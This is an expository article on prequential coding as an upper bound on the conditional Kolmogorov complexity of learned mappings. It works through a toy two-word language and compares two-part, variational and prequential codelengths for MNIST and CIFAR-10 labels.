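# Prequential coding as an estimator of the complexity of learned mappings

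## Description length, Kolmogorov complexity and learned mappings

Prequential coding measures how many bits are needed to send a set of outputs to someone who already has the matching inputs. The sender and receiver train identical copies of a model on the outputs sent so far and use them to encode and decode the next ones. Machine learning researchers use the total to estimate how complex a learned mapping is, such as the mapping from photographs to labels or from sentences to what they stand for. The estimate is based on older results about programs, codes and probabilities.

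Suppose every sentence in a toy language has two words and stands for a coloured shape. Under a word-by-word mapping, the first word fixes the colour and the second fixes the shape, so anyone who knows the words can work out what any sentence stands for. A random mapping shuffles the same objects among the sentences, so "red circle" may stand for a green square and "red square" for a blue star. Nearly everyone would call the word-by-word mapping simpler, but it is harder to say how much simpler in a unit that would still apply if the objects were vectors with a thousand coordinates and no visible pattern.

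Both mappings are functions from sentences to objects, so asking whether a rule connects the two does not distinguish them. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, raise this objection to the usual account of compositionality, in which the structure of an expression and the meanings of its parts determine the meaning of the whole. That account places no restriction on the function that maps structure and parts to meaning, so an arbitrary list of idioms qualifies. They propose looking at how long a description the function needs. With m colours and m shapes, the word-by-word mapping needs a dictionary of 2m entries and one rule for combining them, whereas the random mapping needs a table with an entry for each of the m² sentences. Doubling m doubles the size of the dictionary and quadruples the size of the table.

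### The shortest program

To measure the length of a description, we first have to define what counts as one. The broadest choice is to allow any computer program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of ten thousand 1s, which a short loop can print because it has to contain the number 10,000 but not the string. The first n digits of π also have low complexity, because a program of fixed size can generate them given n, and writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits.

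*A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald) compares three sequences of 10,000 bits that differ in how much they can be compressed. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and with very high probability no program for it is much shorter than the sequence itself. The third has about four 0s for every 1, a regularity that is only statistical but still makes the sequence compressible. A sequence of n independent tosses in which 1 has probability p has a complexity of roughly n·H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) is the binary entropy. For n = 10,000 and p = 0.2, this is about 7,200 bits.

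Sequences of coin tosses are hard to compress because there are too few short programs to produce them all. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n−k bits, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one in 2ᵏ of the n-bit strings has a complexity below n−k. For k = 10, this means that fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits.

Mappings call for a conditional version of the same quantity. K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when someone supplies x as input. Grünwald and Vitányi (2010), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, write it as

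K(y|x) = min { l(p) : U(⟨p, x⟩) = y },

where U is a fixed universal machine, one that can simulate every other, and l(p) is the length of the program p. The input x comes free of charge. If every output is its input spelled backwards, K(y|x) is a small constant however complicated the inputs are. For the toy language, x is the list of sentences and y the list of objects in the same order. K(y|x) is then small under the word-by-word mapping and, for nearly every way of shuffling, close to the size of the table under the random mapping.

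### What depends on the programming language

The definition seems to hang on an arbitrary choice, since a program that is short in Java may be long in LISP. The invariance theorem limits the damage. Someone can write, in LISP, a compiler that translates Java programs. Put that compiler in front of the shortest Java program for x and the result is a LISP program for x, so

K_LISP(x) ≤ K_Java(x) + c,

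where c is the length of the compiler. The same argument runs in the other direction. The two complexities therefore differ by at most a constant, and the constant does not depend on x.

This is enough for statements about growth, since the table for the random mapping outgrows the dictionary in every general-purpose language once m is large. The theorem gives little support to a single figure, so Grünwald and Vitányi call a statement of the form "K(a) = b" not very meaningful. With three colours and three shapes, the compiler constant could be larger than everything else. One could even design a language in which a single built-in instruction prints this particular shuffled table, which would make the random mapping the simple one.

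Researchers disagree about how much the choice of language matters in practice. Elmoznino and colleagues think the worry is often overblown, because reasonable languages contain no primitives tailored to the object being described and the constants between them are fairly small. Grünwald is more concerned, because real samples are often small, in which case the theorem offers little help and the preferred explanation may depend on arbitrary details of syntax. Both views can be right, since comparisons within one fixed language, on plenty of data, are more reliable than absolute values or small differences. The same caution applies when a neural network and its training procedure take the place of the programming language.

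### Upper bounds without the true value

No program can compute K(x) for every x. If one could, another program could use it to go through all strings in order of length and print the first whose complexity exceeds N bits. That second program consists of a fixed part and the number N, which takes about log₂ N bits to write down, so for large N the program is much shorter than N bits. It would then describe, in fewer than N bits, a string whose shortest description is longer than N bits, which is a contradiction. The argument resembles the Berry paradox, which Grünwald and Vitányi recount. The phrase "the least natural number that cannot be described in less than twenty words" itself describes that number in thirteen words.

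One can approximate K(x) from above by running all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and keeping the shortest one that has printed x so far. The length of that program never increases and eventually reaches K(x). In general, nobody can tell when it has, because a shorter program that is still running may yet print x. The procedure is also far too slow to use.

An ordinary compressor also gives an upper bound, in a fraction of a second. If gzip turns x into a file of 5,000 bits, then that file together with the decompression routine is a program that prints x, so K(x) is at most 5,000 bits plus the length of the routine. The routine is the same for every x, so its length cancels when one compares the bounds for different strings. A short encoding therefore proves that a string is simple, but a long one doesn't prove that it is complex, because the compressor may be unsuited to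 it. For example, gzip works mainly by replacing repeated stretches, so it hardly shortens the binary digits of π, even though their complexity is tiny. Failing to compress the random mapping therefore can't establish that it is complex. We call it complex because someone shuffled it and the counting argument shows that nearly all shuffles are complex.

The minimum description length (MDL) principle turns such bounds into a practical method. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), the best explanation of a data set is the one that provides its shortest description. Grünwald presents the practical versions of MDL as deliberately scaled-down forms of Kolmogorov complexity. They use a description method narrow enough that the shortest description is computable, but broad enough to capture the regularities one expects. As a result, some regular data will go uncompressed.

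### From probabilities to bits

A predictive model can serve as the description method because probabilities can be converted into codelengths and codelengths into probabilities. A codelength is the number of bits that a given code needs to transmit the data. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where a codeword ends. The Kraft inequality states that a prefix code with codeword lengths l₁, l₂, … exists exactly when the sum of 2^(−lᵢ) is at most 1. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, for instance, give ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1. Because the sum cannot exceed 1, its terms can be treated as probabilities, and a codeword of l bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−l). Conversely, the Shannon–Fano code assigns an outcome of probability p a codeword of at least log₂(1/p) bits and less than one bit more.

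Rounding up for each output separately would be wasteful, but a code for the whole sequence pays the rounding only once. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, put the result in terms of a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both have the inputs x₁, …, xₙ, and both have agreed in advance on a model p that gives each possible label a probability. Alice can then send the labels in

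L(y|x) = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ)

bits, with at most one extra bit for the entire sequence. Nobody has to build the code, since only its length matters.

The sum is the cross-entropy loss that practitioners minimize when they train a classifier. Software usually reports this loss as an average in natural logarithms, so multiplying by n and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) gives the total in bits. A label that the model gave probability 0.99 takes about 0.015 bits to encode, one given probability ½ takes one bit, and one given probability 0.01 takes 6.6 bits.

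The uniform code involves no learning. It treats all outputs as equally likely, so with c possible labels each label takes log₂ c bits and the whole set takes n log₂ c. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so its labels take 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits. This is the baseline that any learned code has to beat. Random labels almost certainly can't be compressed much below it. Blier and Ollivier prove, by the same counting argument as before, that for labels drawn uniformly at random every possible code needs at least n log₂ c − δ − 1 bits, with probability at least 1 − 2^(−δ). With δ = 20, the chance of saving more than 21 of the 166,000 bits is below one in a million.

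### The receiver does not have the model

The formula for L(y|x) requires Alice and Bob to share the model before she sends anything. A trained network does not meet that condition, because Alice obtained its parameters by training on the labels, which Bob does not have.

Summed cross-entropy can greatly understate the description length of the labels if the network's parameters are left out. Blier and Ollivier note, citing earlier work, that convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, can reach 100% accuracy on randomly labelled training images. The summed cross-entropy of such a network on its own training labels can fall close to zero, but by the counting argument, sending 50,000 random labels takes about 166 kbits. The missing bits are in the network's parameters, so the total description length must include those too.

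The obvious remedy is a two-part code. Alice first sends the parameters θ and then the labels, encoded with the model that θ defines:

L(two-part) = L(θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ).

This works well for small models. Grünwald gives the example of fitting a polynomial to points. A higher degree leaves smaller errors to encode but adds coefficients to send, and the total is smallest for a polynomial that is fairly simple and fits well but not perfectly. Because the total includes the parameters, minimizing it guards against overfitting without a separate test set.

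Sending a neural network with one million parameters, each stored as a 32-bit number, takes 32 million bits before Alice has sent any labels. That is nearly 200 times the 166 kbits that the uniform code uses to send all the CIFAR-10 labels. At 32 bits per parameter, any network with more than about 5,200 parameters (166,000 divided by 32) makes the message longer than the uniform code's, even if it predicts every label with certainty. Pruning the network and storing its weights less precisely shortens the message, but the published schemes of this kind that Blier and Ollivier collected still produced messages far longer than the uniform code's.

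The 32 million bits are a valid upper bound on K(y|x), up to the usual constant, but the bound is useless because it reflects a poor way of writing down a network. It gives no reason to think that the mapping from images to labels is complex. Grünwald points out the general problem that the same hypothesis can have a long description under one code and a short one under another, so the first term of a two-part code is in danger of becoming arbitrary. The weights also have a much shorter description than a list of their values, since the architecture, training procedure and random seed reproduce them exactly, given the labels. Bob has no labels at the start, but he receives them as the transmission goes on.

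### Origins

Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the complexity K independently in the 1960s. Solomonoff, whose main paper appeared in 1964, wanted a theory of prediction and identified the ultimate model of a data sequence with the shortest program that prints it. Jorma Rissanen made the idea usable for working statisticians and founded MDL on it. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, counted the digits needed to write down an observed time series under a given model, and chose the model's structure and numerical parameters to minimize that count.

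The early versions used two-part codes, which needed a cumbersome procedure for rounding the parameters to a finite grid. By 1984 Rissanen had realized that a one-part code, with no separate message for the parameters, could avoid this problem. The statistician Philip Dawid set out what he called the prequential approach in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). The word is short for "predictive sequential" (Skouras and Dawid, 1999, *On efficient probability forecasting systems*), and the approach judges a forecaster by comparing a series of probability forecasts, issued one at a time, with what then happened. The −log₂ p rule turns such a series into a code. If each forecast depends only on earlier outcomes, Bob can compute it from what he has already received, so Alice never has to send a parameter.

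## How the prequential codelength is computed and why it is an upper bound

Bob can compute each forecast himself only if he trains exactly as Alice does. So before Alice sends any labels, they agree on a learner, which is everything used to turn data into a trained model: the architecture, initial weights, optimizer, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), stopping rule and random seed. They also agree on a block schedule, a list of dataset sizes t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n at which they will retrain.

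Blier and Ollivier give the procedure for neural networks:

1. Alice sends the first t₁ labels with the uniform code, because neither side has anything to train on yet.
2. Bob decodes them. Both sides now train a model on the same t₁ pairs of inputs and labels, and because they run the same program on the same data they end up with the same weights.
3. For each input in the next block, the model gives every possible label a probability. Alice encodes the true labels with these probabilities, at −log₂ p bits each.
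4. Bob runs his copy of the model on the same inputs, obtains the same probabilities and decodes the labels.
5. Both add the new block to their training data, retrain on everything sent so far and go back to step 3, until Bob has all n labels.

After receiving the last block, Bob can train once more on the full set and obtain Alice's final network, even though she never sent him any weights. A network with a million parameters therefore needs no more bits than a network with ten if the two predict each new block equally well.

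### One label at a time, or in blocks

In the simplest version, Alice and Bob retrain after every label. Write pₖ for the model that the learner produces from the first k pairs, with p₀ for its predictions before it has seen any. The prequential codelength is then

L_preq(y|x) = −Σ log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ|xᵢ), with i running from 1 to n.

The prequential codelength differs from the cross-entropy of a single shared model only in the subscript. Each label is encoded using a model trained only on the labels before it.

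Multiplying the n probabilities gives a probability for the whole sequence of labels. These products sum to 1 over all possible sequences, because the last factor sums to 1 over the values of the last label, then the factor before it does the same, and so on back to the first. The Kraft inequality therefore guarantees a prefix code in which the length of each sequence's codeword is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, rounded up to a whole number of bits.

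*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) notes that arithmetic coding comes close to this length in practice. Alice starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first labels in proportion to their probabilities. She keeps the piece that belongs to the true label, divides that piece for the second label, and continues to the end. She then sends a binary fraction that identifies the final piece, and a smaller piece takes more bits to identify. Bob has to train between decoding the first label and the second, and he can do so because he can decode the first before he knows how to divide the interval for the second.

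Retraining a neural network after every label takes too much computation, so researchers use blocks. Let L_s be the number of bits for the block that follows the s-th training run:

L_s = −Σ log₂ p_{t_s}(yᵢ|xᵢ), with i running from t_s + 1 to t_{s+1}.

With c possible labels, the total is

L_preq(y|x) = t₁ log₂ c + L₁ + L₂ + … + L_{S−1}.

Papers on the method usually write K for the number of classes, which is easy to confuse with Kolmogorov complexity. Blier and Ollivier's printed formula has an extra term, for s = 0, which would count the codelength of the first block's labels twice. Their pseudocode starts at s = 1, as does the formula in Voita and Titov (2020), *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, which applies the code to language models.

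For CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier retrained after 10 labels and then each time the number of labels doubled, up to 40,960. The first 10 labels take 10 × log₂ 10, or about 33, bits to encode. This schedule needs 13 training runs, and one pass over all 13 training sets covers 81,910 images. Retraining after every label would need 49,999 runs, and one pass over all their training sets would cover about 1.25 billion images.

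A learner can also keep its weights and update them instead of starting again. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes a version in which Alice encodes a label with the current weights, she and Bob take the same training step on it, and she encodes the next label with the updated weights. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, add replay, in which the network trains again on earlier examples as new ones arrive. These are all prequential codes, because each probability depends only on labels that Bob already has, but they can give different total codelengths for the same data.

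### The area under a learning curve

The prequential codelength is the total area of the bars in a plot of the number of bits for the next label against the number of labels already sent. Each label's bar is one unit wide, and its height is the number of bits used to encode that label. Sending labels in blocks turns the smooth curve into a staircase, usually with a somewhat larger area, because Alice encodes the last labels of a block with a model that hasn't trained on the first ones.

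This is a learning curve with loss on the vertical axis instead of accuracy. The area under it is small if the learner picks up the pattern after a few hundred examples and large if it needs tens of thousands, even if the final loss is the same. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) concludes that a simple model is one that a learner acquires quickly. How quickly depends on the learner, since another one may start with a different prior over the data.

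Bornschein and colleagues built an image set on which the area under the loss curve distinguishes models that final performance does not. Each image overlays three handwritten digits, one red, one green and one blue, and the label is the red digit. They trained a small convolutional network on 100,000 of these images, using the red channel alone, red and green, or all three. Performance on held-out images did not clearly favor any version, but the codelength was about 300 nats (roughly 430 bits) shorter for the network that saw only red. Most of the difference built up over the first 2,000 or so examples, while the other networks were still learning to ignore the extra digits.

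The height of each bar must be the loss on a label before the learner trains on it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls this a central detail because it makes the recorded losses estimates of the test loss. It also means that a network can't shorten the code by memorizing random labels. Suppose the network has fitted every label so far and assigns probability 0.9 to its guess for the next one, with the remaining 0.1 spread evenly over the other nine classes. If the labels are random, the guess is right one time in ten, and the average codelength is about 5.9 bits per label, compared with 3.3 for the uniform code.

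### Why the total is an upper bound

To show that the prequential codelength bounds K(y|x) from above, it is enough to write Bob's side of the procedure as a program. The program has three parts:

- a fixed loop that trains, decodes and appends labels,
- the learner, written as code,
- the bits that Alice sent.

It takes the inputs x. The loop runs the learner on the pairs decoded so far, uses the resulting model to get probabilities for the next label, reads enough of Alice's bits to decode it, and adds it to the training data. When there is a label for every input, the program prints them all and halts. It is a program that prints y when someone supplies x, so it can't be shorter than the shortest one. Adding up the lengths of its parts gives

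K(y|x) ≤ L_preq(y|x) + K(learner) + constant.

K(learner) is the length of the shortest program that specifies the learner and its block schedule. The constant covers the loop, the decoder, the rounding and the markers that separate the parts. It depends on the programming language but not on the data or the learner.

The same result follows from a coding theorem in Li and Vitányi's textbook, which *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites. For any distribution P that a program can approximate from below, K(x) is at most −log₂ P(x) plus K(P) plus a constant. Here P is the product of the learner's successive predictions, and a program for P needs only the learner and a loop. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives a conditional form of the theorem for a universal distribution, with one fixed decoder for all side information. The prequential decoder is also the same for all inputs, so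 the constant doesn't grow with the dataset.

The bound holds however the data were generated, so the labels need not be independent draws from a distribution. The pairs may come in any order, although the order can change the total. A poor learner still gives a valid but loose bound. Training must always finish, however, or the program would not halt. Blier and Ollivier therefore require an explicit stopping criterion.

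*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the inequality for whole datasets and states that K(learner) is approximately zero for a short program such as stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. This is reasonable when the codelength is large, but even a two-kilobyte training script is 16,000 bits, not counting the software libraries it calls. That is about a tenth of the 166,000 bits that the uniform code takes for CIFAR-10, and for a small dataset it could exceed everything else in the bound.

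Leaving K(learner) out altogether would make the bound worthless. One could write a "learner" that contains all the labels and predicts each with certainty. This would bring the prequential codelength to zero by moving the bits into the learner, where they would not be counted. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) notes more generally that the description of modelling choices grows large when they include specific information about the dataset.

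Published codelengths normally leave out K(learner). If a researcher compares two datasets under one learner, this term cancels, just as the length of gzip's decompression routine cancels when comparing two gzipped files. The difference between the two codelengths still may not equal the difference between the two complexities, because one upper bound may be looser than the other. With two different learners the term doesn't cancel, and *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* recommends counting it when the approaches are very different.

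### What Alice and Bob must share or pay for

Alice may use anything that Bob can reproduce from the agreement, the inputs and the labels he already has. She has to send him anything else she uses, and those bits count towards the total.

Randomness in training is the most common reason Bob's model might differ from Alice's. Networks often start from random weights, and many train with dropout, which switches off random units at each step, or with data augmentation, which randomly crops or flips the images. If Bob's random choices differed from Alice's, his model would give different probabilities and he would decode the wrong labels. Blier and Ollivier have Alice send the random seed first, which makes training deterministic. Their arithmetic must also match exactly, since parallel hardware can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. In practice, researchers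 compute the length of the message without sending it, so this problem rarely affects them.

Sending the hyperparameters takes few bits, but those bits count toward the codelength. In most of their experiments, Bornschein and colleagues ran each method 250 times with randomly chosen hyperparameters and looked for the shortest codelength. If Alice and Bob generate the same list of 250 settings from a shared seed, she can identify the best one in log₂ 250, or about 8, bits. Likewise, if someone tries a thousand seeds and reports the best result, identifying that seed takes 10 bits. These additions are negligible for a codelength of tens of thousands of bits, but they would matter for a codelength of fifty.

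Bob may be unable to decode the labels if the stopping rule depends on labels he doesn't have yet. For example, many training scripts stop when the loss on a validation set no longer falls, and Bob can follow this rule only if he has the validation labels. Bornschein and colleagues avoid a similar problem when they calibrate their models, that is, adjust how confident the predictions are. In the version that retrains from scratch, they set aside 10% of the labels already sent and calibrate on those. Alice can also use labels she hasn't sent yet to decide when to stop, provided she sends Bob her choice and counts those bits in the codelength. In one variant, Blier and Ollivier pick the number of training passes, up to ten, that works best on the coming block. Sending this choice takes about 3.3 bits per block.

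If the learner starts from a network pretrained on other data, Bob needs that network too, so K(learner) includes either its weights or a program that reproduces them.

### A language of 64 sentences

An enlarged version of the toy language is small enough to work out by hand. It has eight words for the first position and eight for the second, which makes 64 sentences. Each sentence stands for a different one of 64 objects, and each object has one of eight colours and one of eight shapes. Bob has the list of sentences, and Alice must tell him what each one stands for. With the uniform code, each object takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits and the whole list takes 384 bits.

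A learner for the word-by-word mapping can store the colour or shape that went with each word in each position. It gives a stored value probability 1, and for a new word it gives each of the eight values probability ⅛. If the first sentence is "ba ti", which stands for a red circle, both words are new, so encoding the object takes 3 + 3 = 6 bits. If "ba lo" comes next, the colour takes 0 bits and the shape takes 3. A later "ku lo" takes 3 bits for the colour, and from then on "ku ti" takes 0 bits, although Bob has never seen that sentence before. Each of the 16 words adds 3 bits the first time it appears, so the total is 48 bits whatever the order of the sentences.

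A code shorter than 48 bits is possible. A learner with the added built-in constraint that different words stand for different colours and shapes could rule out the values already taken, and would need 2 × log₂(8!), or about 31 bits. If the words and the values were numbered in the same order, a program could copy the numbers.

Under the random mapping, knowing the objects for "ba ti" and "ku lo" no longer helps predict the object for "ba lo". A lookup learner, which stores whole sentences, gives all 64 objects equal probability whenever a sentence is new. Each new sentence therefore takes 6 bits, and the total is 64 × 6 = 384 bits, the same as the uniform code. If the learner rules out objects it has already seen, the first sentence takes log₂ 64 bits, the second takes log₂ 63, and the last takes 0, for a total of log₂(64!), or about 296 bits.

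This table gives the learning curves as numbers. The bits for the word-by-word mapping are averages over random orders of the sentences.

| Learner and mapping | 1st sentence | 11th | 21st | 31st | 64th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores words, word-by-word mapping | 6 | 1.67 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 | 48 |
| Stores sentences, random mapping | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 384 |
| Stores sentences and rules out used objects, random mapping | 6 | 5.75 | 5.46 | 5.09 | 0 | 296 |

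For the random mapping, 296 bits is close to the best any code can do. There are 64! ways to assign the objects, and by the counting argument fewer than one in a thousand of them has a program shorter than 286 bits. The codelength alone couldn't establish this, because the lookup learner also needs 384 bits, or 296 with the exclusion rule, on the word-by-word mapping. The lookup learner treats each sentence as a whole, so it can't use the words to shorten the code.

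On the random mapping, the codelength of the learner that stores words becomes infinite as soon as a known word appears with a new colour, because the learner gives the true object probability zero. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) mentions the standard remedy, a small pseudo-count for each class that keeps every probability above zero. Suppose the learner gives a stored value probability 0.93 and each of the other seven 0.01. Encoding a correctly predicted value then takes 0.10 bits, and the total for the word-by-word mapping rises from 48 to about 60 bits. The total for the random mapping averages about 711 bits, nearly twice that of the uniform code.

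Comparing 48 bits with 296 therefore changes the learner as well as the mapping. To use the same learner for both mappings, we can combine the two learners. The combined learner starts with a weight of ½ on each: the one that stores words, and the one that stores sentences and rules out used objects. It predicts with their weighted average and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each sentence. It gives the whole sequence at least half the probability that the better of the two learners does, so its total is at most one bit longer. The total is then 49 bits for the word-by-word mapping and 297 for the random one. K(learner) is the same in both bounds and cancels when we subtract them, although for such a small language it would be much larger than either total.

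If every sentence is repeated 50 times, always with the same object, the list has 3,200 items and the uniform code takes 19,200 bits. The learners in the table still need only 48, 384 and 296 bits, because they predict each repeat with probability 1. On the random mapping, the plain lookup learner's codelength falls from 100% of the uniform code's to 2%, although the mapping hasn't changed. The ratio to the uniform code therefore partly reflects how often the data repeat, and the number of bits is the better figure for comparing mappings.

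Repeats still add some bits with a neural network, because it normally leaves some probability on wrong answers. With the earlier probabilities of 0.93 and 0.01, each of the 6,384 correct predictions in the 3,200 items adds 0.10 bits. This brings the total for the word-by-word mapping to about 716 bits, of which only 48 come from learning the words.

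## Blier and Ollivier's measurements on image classifiers

We could build a learner to suit the mapping in the toy language, but nobody can write one by hand for photographs. The networks that classify photographs well often have more parameters than their training labels have bits. Blier and Ollivier asked whether these networks still compress the labels when the total code length includes the description of the network. If the best classifiers did not, the MDL principle would be a poor guide to which models predict well.

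Blier and Ollivier used standard networks and existing training methods to calculate how many bits several codes use for the labels of CIFAR-10 and MNIST. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The uniform code uses 166 kbits for the CIFAR-10 labels and 199 kbits for the MNIST labels.

### Codes that send the weights

For two-part codes, Blier and Ollivier relied on published networks. Storing every weight as a 32-bit number takes more than 8.6 Mbits for a good MNIST classifier and more than 428 Mbits for a good CIFAR-10 classifier. Compression methods designed for small devices reduce these to about 400 kbits and 14 Mbits, which are 2 and 83 times the length of the uniform code. These figures cover only the weights, because the publications did not always report the loss needed to compute the bits for the labels.

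A less common method came closer. Alice and Bob use a shared seed to pick a random low-dimensional subspace of the space of all weights. Alice trains the network only within this subspace, so she only has to send her coordinates in it. LeNet, a small convolutional network, needs 290 coordinates to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST and 2,900 to reach about 70% on CIFAR-10. At 32 bits each, the coordinates take 9.28 and 92.8 kbits, again not counting the labels. If the network were equally sure of every guess, the labels would add roughly 47 kbits on MNIST and 92 kbits on CIFAR-10. The total would then be well below the uniform code's on MNIST and somewhat above it on CIFAR-10.

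### The variational code

A network rarely needs its weights to 32 bits of precision, since small changes to most of them hardly affect its predictions. The variational code exploits this by describing each weight as a probability distribution. Alice and Bob first agree on a prior α over the weights, and Alice then trains a second distribution β, which is narrow for weights that must be exact and wide for the others. The codelength is

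L_var(y|x) = KL(β‖α) + E_β[−Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)].

The second term is the average number of bits for the labels when the weights θ are drawn from β. KL(β‖α) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log₂(β(θ)/α(θ)), and it measures how far β is from the prior α. A weight whose distribution equals the prior adds no bits. With normal distributions, a weight adds about 3 bits if its β is one eighth as wide as the prior and centred one prior standard deviation from zero.

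The "bits-back" argument explains how Alice can send weights in so few bits, assuming she also has an unrelated file to send. She uses bits from that file, in place of coin tosses, to draw θ from β. She then sends θ encoded with the prior, followed by the labels encoded with the network that θ defines. Once Bob has decoded the labels, he can repeat Alice's training to find β and work out which bits of the file must have led to this θ. Since he receives those bits without a separate message, they are subtracted from the number used to send the weights, leaving KL(β‖α) on average.

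Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp brought this technique to neural networks in 1993, and it became the usual way to estimate a network's description length. Blier and Ollivier gave each weight its own normal distribution, with a normal prior of standard deviation 0.05, and minimized L_var by gradient descent. On CIFAR-10 the code length was 89.0 kbits, a little over half that of the uniform code. For MNIST, they report 22.2 kbits in one table but 24.1 kbits in the text and a second table. The test accuracies differ in the same places, with 98.2% or 95.5% on MNIST and 66.5% or 61.6% on CIFAR-10.

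Networks compress the labels under the variational code, but the ones that compressed best were small and predicted poorly. Ordinary training at the time reached 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Someone who trusted this code could have concluded that the best classifiers compress poorly.

### The prequential results

For the prequential code on MNIST, Blier and Ollivier tried a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units and a convolutional network with eight convolutional layers. They retrained after 8 labels and at each doubling up to 32,768, so nearly half of the 60,000 labels fell in the last block. On CIFAR-10, with the schedule of 10 to 40,960 labels described earlier, they compared five learners:

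- a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 units,
- a shallow network with one hidden layer of 5,000 units,
- a small network with four convolutional layers,
- a VGG network, a standard deep design, with 13 convolutional layers,
- the same VGG network trained with data augmentation and batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network during training.

The largest convolutional networks gave the shortest codes. On MNIST, the eight-layer network needed 4.10 kbits, or about 0.07 bits per label, compared with 3.32 bits per label for the uniform code. On CIFAR-10, the VGG network with augmentation and batch normalization needed 45.3 kbits, or 0.91 bits per label. The same architecture without them gave a longer code, so the codelength depends on the training procedure as well as the architecture.

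| Code | MNIST (kbits) | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10 (kbits) | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| 32-bit weights, labels left out | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Compressed weights, labels left out | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Random subspace, labels left out | over 9.28 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 or 24.1 | 98.2% or 95.5% | 89.0 | 66.5% or 61.6% |
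| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The prequential code is five to six times shorter than the variational code on MNIST, whichever of the two variational figures is right, and about half as long on CIFAR-10. Choosing networks by their prequential code length also selects ones that classify well. Networks with millions of parameters can therefore compress 50,000 labels.

The saving also gives an estimate of how much information the images contain about their labels. If images and labels come from a joint distribution, a code that uses the images can save, on average, at most their mutual information compared with the best code that ignores the images. The CIFAR-10 network saved about 2.4 of the 3.32 bits per label, so the mutual information is at least roughly 2.4 bits.

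### Why the variational code did so badly

The comparison surprised Blier and Ollivier because the variational codelength was so long even though variational training minimizes it. The prequential codelength is a by-product of ordinary training, which is not designed to minimize it.

Theory did not predict a large gap between the codes either. For a well-behaved model with d parameters, and n labels that come from that model, the two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all approach the same length, n·H(Y|X) + (d/2) log₂ n, up to a constant. Deep networks violate the assumptions behind this formula. With a million parameters and 50,000 labels, the formula's second term alone would be 7.8 million bits, about 170 times the whole prequential codelength for CIFAR-10.

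Blier and Ollivier left the cause open, but an identity narrows it down:

L_var = L_Bayes + KL(β‖posterior).

L_Bayes is the codelength from averaging the predictions of all possible weights, weighted by the prior. The posterior is the distribution over weights that Bayes' rule gives after seeing the labels. (The paper prints the two arguments of the divergence in the opposite order.) The extra term could be large because gradient descent fails to find the best β, or because even the best set of independent normal distributions approximates the posterior poorly. L_Bayes itself could also be longer than the prequential codelength. Blier and Ollivier thought the choice of prior was unlikely to be the cause, since several other normal priors gave similar results.

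Later work supports the idea that independent normal distributions are too simple. Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, note that many different settings of the weights define exactly the same network. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes no predictions. The posterior therefore has many equivalent peaks, and a β that covers only one of them diverges more from the prior than one that covers them all, although both predict equally well. This penalty disappears if β returns to the prior, so minimizing L_var pushes β toward the prior. They worked this out exactly for a linear model with redundant weights, where the best β returned to the prior as the number of weights grew.

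They also cite an earlier proof that, under certain conditions, the best β of this kind stops depending on the data as a network gets wider. This fits the 2018 finding that small networks did best under the variational code. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) reports 86.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation, for a β in which the weights of different layers depend on one another. That is far above the 2018 variational results, although accuracy is only indirect evidence about codelength.

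The usual choice of β may thus explain the variational code's poor results. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that an asymptotically optimal family of variational codes exists for Transformer encoders, a type of network common in language processing. The proof does not show that training will find these codes, and anyone who uses one still has to pick a prior that can seem arbitrary.

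### Random labels

The counting argument described earlier shows that almost no list of random labels has a program much shorter than the uniform code. The argument doesn't depend on any property of networks, so the limit applies to every architecture and training method.

Blier and Ollivier also tried random labels on MNIST, using a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 200 units. The network could fit these labels with ordinary training. With variational training, the codelength converged to that of the uniform code and KL(β‖α) fell to about zero, so the weights held no information about the labels. On the true labels, the total codelength was shorter than the uniform code's, and the weights accounted for about half of it.

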